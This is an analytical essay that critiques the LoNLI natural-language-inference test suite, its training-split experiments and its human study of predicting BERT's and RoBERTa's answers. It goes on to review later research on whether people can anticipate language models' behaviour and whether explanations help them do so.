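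This test was much easier than it sounds. LoNLI has 1,000 examples per template, so 1 percent of it is about ten examples of each template, or 3,630 in total. The test examples come from the same 363 templates and differ from the training examples mainly in the words that fill the blanks. A model might train on "George and Michael are from Germany and Australia respectively" and then be tested on the same sentence with Helen and Barbara, Canada and Brazil. Every example of a template has the same label, so the model only has to recognise the template and output its label.

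Recognising a template can take some skill. To tell "Helen is from Canada" from "Helen is from Brazil", a model must work out which country in the premise goes with the first person listed. That is part of understanding "respectively", but a model could also do this with separate rules for lists of two and three people.

Other templates seem to let a model skip the reasoning. In every birth-year example printed in the two papers, the person named second is the older one. If this holds throughout the data, a model can learn that the second person was always born first and ignore the years. The distance templates appear to have the same flaw. In every printed example, the second city is the nearer one. For instance, San Diego is listed as 82 miles from Sacramento and 27 from Boston, and Boston as 865 miles from New York and 420 from Houston. A perfect score on these templates after training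 on LoNLI is no evidence that the model can compare numbers.

### Inoculation

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, had already worked out a way to interpret this kind of experiment. They take a model that fails a difficult test set, train it briefly on a few examples from that set, and then measure its accuracy on both the difficult set and the original data. There are three main outcomes:

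- The model now does well on both. The original training data probably lacked variety, and the model could learn the missing material.
- Neither score changes much. The weakness probably lies in the model itself.
- The score on the original data falls. The two datasets conflict somehow, perhaps because they have a different mix of labels, or because a word predicts the label in one and not in the other.

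They tried this on existing "stress tests" for NLI, using two older kinds of model trained on MultiNLI. Some of the tests add a pointless phrase such as "and false is not true" to the hypothesis. Training on only 100 examples let one of the models recover more than 90 percent of the accuracy it had lost on these tests, without meaningfully lowering its MultiNLI score. Training barely helped on tests with misspelled words.

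Their result on numerical reasoning is the most relevant to LoNLI. One model caught up completely after 100 examples, but its MultiNLI score dropped substantially. Liu and colleagues thought it unlikely that a model could learn algebra from so few examples, so they looked at the data and found that three simple rules got more than 80 percent of the answers right. For instance, 35 percent of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95 percent of those had the label "neutral".

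LoNLI's quick gains could have the same cause. Applying the method properly would require RoBERTa's MultiNLI accuracy after training on LoNLI. Tarunesh and colleagues used that accuracy to choose their training settings but did not report it. A drop in that accuracy would not be surprising. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) describes a similar experiment on the table-reasoning dataset InfoTabs, in which RoBERTa-large improved on the altered tests but got worse on the original ones after training on 100 to 300 altered examples.

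A random split of the data also makes the test examples as easy as the training examples. Chen and Gao (2022), in *CURRICULUM*, used a stricter test on NLI datasets for 36 linguistic phenomena. They measured the difficulty of each example by how much the sentences help a model to find the right label:

$$\text{PVI}(x \to y) = -\log_2 f_{\varnothing}(y) + \log_2 f_x(y)$$

Here $f_x(y)$ is the probability that a trained model assigns to the correct label $y$ given the sentences $x$, and $f_{\varnothing}(y)$ is the probability from a model that gets an empty input and can only learn how common each label is. A high value means an easy example. Chen and Gao divided each dataset into an easy and a hard part and tested whether models trained on one part could succeed on the other. The models succeeded for 22 percent of the phenomena and failed for 58 percent. The successes included Boolean, conditional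 and comparative logic, which is some evidence that models can learn these three in a way that generalizes beyond their training examples. LoNLI's own small-sample experiment can't show this for any capability.

### Leaving out one capability

In a much harder test, Tarunesh and colleagues removed one capability from LoNLI, trained RoBERTa-large on most of the remaining data, and tested it on the removed capability. They repeated this for each of the 17 capabilities.

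Average accuracy on the held-out capability was 70.5 percent for the RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI and 64.8 percent for the one without that training. Accuracy varied a lot between capabilities, with standard deviations of about 21 and 17 points. The authors conclude that most capabilities need some information or reasoning that the others don't supply. They compared these results with those of a model trained on all 17 capabilities, which had a big advantage because it had seen the test templates.

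A more useful comparison is with the same RoBERTa before it had seen any of LoNLI, when its scores averaged about 75 percent across the 17 capabilities. (The 66.5 percent reported for the whole suite is lower because it gives more weight to capabilities with many templates.) On average, then, training on 16 capabilities did not improve performance on the one left out, and may have slightly reduced it. This comparison supports the authors' conclusion better than their own does.

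The RoBERTa model without MultiNLI training had never seen an NLI example before LoNLI, but some of what it learned there carried over to the capabilities left out of its training. It scored 64.8 percent, well above the guessing level of about 45 percent. It must have learned what the labels mean, and probably some general skills such as matching names between sentences. The capabilities also overlap, so leaving out numerical reasoning, for example, does not remove every template with numbers.

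The authors then reversed the design and trained on one capability at a time, starting from the RoBERTa model already trained on MultiNLI. Scores rose by an average of 12.9 points on numerical templates and 10.4 on spatial templates, although the other templates contain almost nothing about arithmetic or space. The authors take this as a sign that models easily pick up spurious patterns, which are regularities in the data that predict the label but have no real connection to the reasoning.

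That interpretation is convincing, and the mix of labels is a plausible explanation for the pattern. About a third of MultiNLI's labels are "neutral", compared with about a tenth of LoNLI's. A model trained on almost any part of LoNLI can learn to answer "neutral" less often, which would raise its score on numerical and spatial templates even if it learned nothing about numbers or directions. The gains also had standard deviations of 11.8 and 14.2 points, so some kinds of training probably lowered the scores.

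### Do some capabilities remain harder?

The LoNLI paper concludes that some capabilities "remain harder even with addition of training data" from the suite. The small-sample experiment gives this little support. Four capabilities lagged at 1 percent of the data, but the authors report that RoBERTa got close to 100 percent accuracy with 2 percent. Taxonomic reasoning has only three templates, so at 1 percent the model had seen only about 30 examples of it.

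Implicature is a special case because some of its templates contain the same sentences as templates in other categories but label them differently. After training on LoNLI, the MultiNLI-trained RoBERTa mostly chose the logical label for these sentences. If it did so for all three of the pairs described earlier, it would get three of the 20 implicature templates wrong, which would limit its score to 85 percent however well it understood the sentences. The held-out test has the same problem, since a model trained on everything except implicature learns the logical label for sentences that the implicature templates label pragmatically.

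In the introduction, the authors also claim that quantifier, implicature, spatial, temporal and numerical reasoning are hard to learn from other capabilities. The claim about numerical reasoning doesn't fit the rest of the paper, because numerical reasoning isn't on the authors' list of the seven capabilities that suffered most when held out, and it gained the most from training on single, unrelated capabilities.

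These capabilities were hard for models that had trained only on MultiNLI. It is still unclear whether they are also harder to learn, because LoNLI tests only the two extremes of new words in familiar templates and whole capabilities that the model has never seen. Luz de Araujo and Roth also test a case in between, where they hold out one narrow kind of test and keep the rest of its class in the training data. They found that training on a suite alone could lower accuracy even on these closely related tests, and that mixing in ordinary data gave better results. A researcher could run a similar intermediate test with LoNLI by training a model on "respectively" sentences about two or three people and testing it on sentences about five.

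### LoNLI as training data

Others have since trained models on LoNLI. Sileo (2024), in *tasksource*, describes a large collection of public language datasets with a shared framework for preparing them, which makes it easy to train one model on many tasks. The page for one resulting model, tasksource's *ModernBERT-base-nli*, lists LoNLI among the model's training data and reports these accuracies, in percent. The RoBERTa-large in the other column was trained only on MultiNLI.

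| Test | ModernBERT-base-nli | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 87 | 90.2 |
| LoNLI | 97 | 66.5 |

The tasksource model is much smaller than RoBERTa-large and a little worse on MultiNLI, but it scores 30 points higher on LoNLI, which it trained on. It also trained on HANS, the word-overlap test, and scores 100 percent there. On the three rounds of ANLI, which people wrote by hand, it scores only 66, 49 and 44 percent, despite training on ANLI too. These results make much more sense if generated sentences are easy to label after training on others with the same pattern than if the model has mastered 17 kinds of reasoning.

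The model also has separate final layers for different datasets. If LoNLI has its own, that layer can learn LoNLI's mix of labels and its conventions without having to fit any other data. Microsoft released LoNLI without a test set, so anyone who trains on it has to make their own split, and a random split puts examples from every template in both the training and test sets.

A score of 97 percent from this model therefore can't be compared with the scores of models that never saw the suite. Other models may have the same problem. The collection page *Tasksource*, by sileod (Sileo's account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face), lists five more NLI models and a set of 5.6 million examples for training language models to follow instructions. Anyone testing a model with LoNLI now has to find out first whether LoNLI was in its training data, and the developers of many large models don't publish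 that information.

A model that has learned the existing templates can only be tested fairly with new ones. Microsoft's release includes the program that generates the sentences. That program could easily produce another 363,000 examples with new names and cities, but the model would pass those too.

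## Whether people could predict the models' answers

In 2021, Tarunesh and colleagues asked ten people to predict BERT's and RoBERTa's answers to the paper's test sentences. The participants predicted about half of BERT's answers correctly and did better with RoBERTa. That difference is the main basis for the word "Trusting" in the paper's title.

### Predictability and trust

Language models often fail on simple sentences after succeeding on harder ones, so users can't easily tell when to rely on them. Tarunesh and colleagues argue that people must be able to anticipate a model's behaviour to trust it, and that researchers had made little effort to measure progress towards more predictable systems. They measure predictability by showing people some of a model's past answers, then asking them to predict its answers to new sentences. Researchers call a model simulatable if people can do this.

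The argument is partly right, because a user who knew that RoBERTa labeled nearly every birth-year comparison as true could ignore its answers on the subject. But predictability isn't enough for trust, since a program that always answers "entailment" is perfectly predictable and useless. People also don't always need to predict the answer itself, only whether it will be right, as when they trust a calculator with sums they couldn't do in their heads.

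### The pilots and the main study

In a first pilot, four computer science students received a model's accuracy on each template and then predicted its answers to particular examples. They scored close to chance.

One reason may be that an accuracy figure doesn't show which label a model will choose. If a model scores 5 percent on a template whose correct label is entailment, its next answer will almost certainly be wrong, but the student still has to choose between contradiction and neutral. A score near 50 percent helps even less, and BERT had many middling scores. There were only four students, but the result is awkward for the project because a test suite mainly produces accuracies of this kind.

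The authors therefore switched to showing individual examples. An appendix table lists a pilot score of 22.0 out of 25, or 88 percent. The paper doesn't explain why the scores in the main study were much lower.

The main study had ten participants from the Linguistics Olympiad, a contest in which students work out the rules of unfamiliar languages from a few sentences. Each made 125 predictions covering 25 templates. To help them, the authors showed five similar examples from either MultiNLI or CheckListNLI, along with the model's answers. The authors also highlighted the words that seemed to have influenced each answer.

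The highlighting came from LIME, a method that Marco Tulio Ribeiro, the first author of CheckList, published with two colleagues in 2016. LIME makes many altered copies of a sentence by deleting words and runs the model on each copy. It then looks for a simple formula $g$ that gives nearly the same results as the model $f$ on these copies, by minimising

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2, \qquad g(z)=w_0+\sum_j w_j z_j$$

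Here $f(z)$ is the probability the model gives to a label for the altered copy $z$. The value $z_j$ is 1 if word $j$ is still there and 0 if not, and $\pi(z)$ gives more weight to copies closer to the original. The words to highlight are those with large weights $w_j$.

LIME works best when words act more or less separately. In a film review that begins "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", it can give "funny" a positive weight and "sucks" a negative one. It works less well for "George and Michael are from Germany and Australia respectively", where the answer depends on how the names and countries pair up. Highlighting "Germany" doesn't show which person the model connected with it.

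### What the scores show

Participants correctly predicted an average of 58.7 of BERT's 125 answers with examples from MultiNLI and 61.4 with examples from CheckListNLI. Random guessing among three labels would average 41.7, so they had clearly learned or already knew something useful.

The extra 2.7 predictions are the study's evidence that CheckListNLI helps people more than ordinary data does, but this evidence is weak. If all the predictions were independent, chance would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. Participants also completed the study in stages, so practice may have raised the later scores.

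With RoBERTa, the authors report a gain of 12.5 percent, but the paper's text never states RoBERTa's score. Starting from 61.4, the score would be about 69 if the gain is relative and about 74 if it is in percentage points, and the two readings support different conclusions. The second seems somewhat more likely, because elsewhere the authors describe a rise in accuracy from 68.2 to 71.1 percent as 2.9%, which is a difference in points.

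Random guessing is also too easy a standard. A participant could ignore the examples altogether and always give the *correct* label, which would match the model's answer whenever the model was right. If the models' accuracy on the 25 templates was the same as on the whole suite, the comparison would look like this:

| Way of predicting | BERT, out of 125 | RoBERTa, out of 125 |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 41.7 | 41.7 |
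| People with MultiNLI examples | 58.7 | not reported |
| People with CheckListNLI examples | 61.4 | about 69 or 77 |
| Always giving the correct label | about 74 | about 85 |

On this assumption, the participants did worse than someone who knew nothing about either model would have done by solving each problem and predicting that the model would give the correct label. The assumption could be wrong, since the two models' scores varied enormously between templates. If BERT was right on only 49 percent of the chosen examples, always predicting the correct label would have worked no better than the participants' guesses.

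### The effect of the model's accuracy

The same rule helps to explain RoBERTa's advantage. People's overall score depends on how often the model is right:

$$S = 125\,\bigl[a\,r + (1-a)\,w\bigr]$$

Here $a$ is the model's accuracy, $r$ is the share of its right answers people predict, and $w$ is the share of its wrong answers they predict. People usually find right answers easier to predict, so $r$ is larger than $w$. Suppose they predict 70 percent of the right answers and 20 percent of the wrong ones for both models. With the models' accuracies on the whole suite, the score would be about 62 for BERT and 68 for RoBERTa. RoBERTa would look more predictable even though people understood its mistakes no better.

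A score of 69 for RoBERTa would therefore need little further explanation. With a score of 77, the gap would be more than 15 predictions, but this effect can add at most 11 because the two models' accuracies differ by 8.8 points. The rest would need another explanation, such as practice or the choice of templates.

RoBERTa may also have been truly easier to predict. Its answers varied less within templates than BERT's did, so people who repeated the model's answer from the examples should have predicted it correctly more often, whether that answer was right or wrong. The paper's interpretation depends on this explanation, which is plausible. Reporting separate scores for the model's right and wrong answers would have tested it.

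*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) had already used a better design. It tested how well 32 undergraduates could predict the answers of models that classified film reviews as positive or negative, or predicted from a person's records whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers chose test items so that the model was right on half and wrong on half. Someone who always gave the true label would therefore score only 50 percent, the same as tossing a coin. With the same balance in the three-label task, that strategy would score 62.5 out of 125 for both BERT and RoBERTa, so a difference in how well people predicted the two models could no longer come from the models' accuracy.

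Hase and Bansal also measured how much explanations helped people predict a model's answers. In one of their two tests, students studied 16 examples with the model's answers and predicted its answers to new ones. They then saw the original examples again with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the other test, they predicted the model's answer to a changed version of an input they had just seen. Across both tests, LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 points on the income data but by only 1.0 point on the reviews, with a margin of error of nearly 10 points. The Olympiad participants were also predicting answers about text, so the LIME highlights may not have helped them much either.

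Students' ratings of an explanation also didn't predict whether they would get the next answer right. So asking participants whether the highlights were useful would not have been a good substitute for measuring their effect.

The participants were people who enjoy linguistic puzzles. They should be unusually good at finding patterns in a few sentences, so their scores may be higher than those of ordinary users. The 1,250 predictions also cover only 25 templates, and a different 25 could easily change the comparison.

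In the main text of the LoNLI paper, Tarunesh and colleagues leave out the human study without explaining why, and the paper's title no longer mentions trust. Dropping the study would have been reasonable, because ten people and an unbalanced set of examples can establish little.

### How people generalise about larger models

Later researchers have studied whether people can tell where a model will be right, which is closer to what users need to know. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked online participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed participants the model's response to a different question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles.

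Most randomly chosen pairs of questions didn't change people's estimates. The changes followed patterns that a program could learn. BERT, which the Olympiad participants had found very hard to predict, predicted these changes better than larger and newer models did.

The paper measures a model's usefulness by

$$\sum_x h(x\mid f)\,t(x,f(x))$$

where $t$ is 1 if model $f$ answers question $x$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and $h(x\mid f)$ is how often people choose to give the model that question. An ordinary benchmark fixes the mix of questions in advance. Here the mix depends on what people believe about the model, so a better model can produce worse results.

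In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user may correctly use the first model only for arithmetic and get no wrong answers, but assume that the second can do all three. If the user asks the second model equal numbers of each kind of question, a third of its answers will be wrong, although it can do everything the first one can.

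They found this pattern when mistakes had serious consequences, because people drew overconfident conclusions about the largest models from short interactions. When mistakes mattered less, larger models matched people's expectations better. The evidence is partly indirect, because the researchers used a program trained on the survey answers to estimate what people would believe about particular models. Still, it is a good reason to doubt that a more accurate model is always easier to use well, even though the comparison of RoBERTa with BERT might suggest that it is.

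People may be predicting models' answers from what they know about other people. According to *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), Vafa and colleagues also found that participants were good at predicting how a person's performance on one task would carry over to another, but poor at doing so for a language model. The same paper describes a 2024 study by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people assumed that what is hard for humans is hard for a model. That assumption is often wrong. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that test questions that are difficult for people are frequently trivial for models. Conversely, Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that larger models still made mistakes on questions people considered easy, so no range of questions was easy enough for users to safely stop checking the answers.

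In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether errors on easy tasks put people off an AI system more than errors on hard ones. The 577 participants could use the system to make diagrams, and the researchers deliberately introduced errors at rates of 10, 30 or 50 percent, on either easier or harder diagrams. People used the system less after seeing more errors, but errors on easy diagrams didn't reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. The experiment measured reliance, so it doesn't show whether participants had learned to predict where the next error would come.

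More capable models can be easier to predict statistically, given enough data. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) used a statistical model to predict language models' decisions from their stated probabilities. It explained 60 to 90 percent of the variation in highly capable models' actions but did much worse for weaker models. The capable models were also more consistent from one setting to another. These results fit the 2021 claim about RoBERTa better than Vafa and colleagues' results do, but a person who has seen five examples may not notice the regularities that a fitted model can capture.

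### Explanations and confidence

The recent experiment most like the Olympiad study is in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026). Hong and Roth showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them how the model would answer an altered version, such as "Do some birds fly?" after "Do all birds fly?" In a second phase, the volunteers also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

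| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, all questions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| After a change of quantifier | 82% | 84% |
| After a reversed assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.21 | 4.38 |

The volunteers scored below 50 percent, the score expected from random guessing, when the new question reversed an assumption behind the first one. Overall, they got 14 more predictions right out of 700 when they had explanations, which is too few to rule out chance. Hong and Roth's summary that explanations "consistently improve" accuracy overstates the human results, because accuracy fell on one of the seven types of question and didn't change on another.

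The volunteers' confidence rose much more than their accuracy. Some abandoned a correct prediction because the explanation included a plausible detail that was irrelevant to GPT-4's next answer. An explanation can therefore make people trust a model more without making them much better at predicting its answers. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so newer models' explanations may be more useful.

Human studies are slow and expensive, and many researchers now use language models instead of people to make the predictions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations raised other models' prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the predicting models can make their predictions without using the explanations. When they do, their scores don't measure how useful the explanations are.

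Hong and Roth's results are another reason for caution. Explanations raised their two machine judges' accuracy by about 15 and 31 points on average, compared with 2 points for people. The comparison isn't exact, because the machine averages cover explanations from three models. The machine judges could also decline to answer, so some of their gain may come from answering more often. But even on the questions the volunteers answered, a machine judge agreed with their predictions only about 60 percent of the time.
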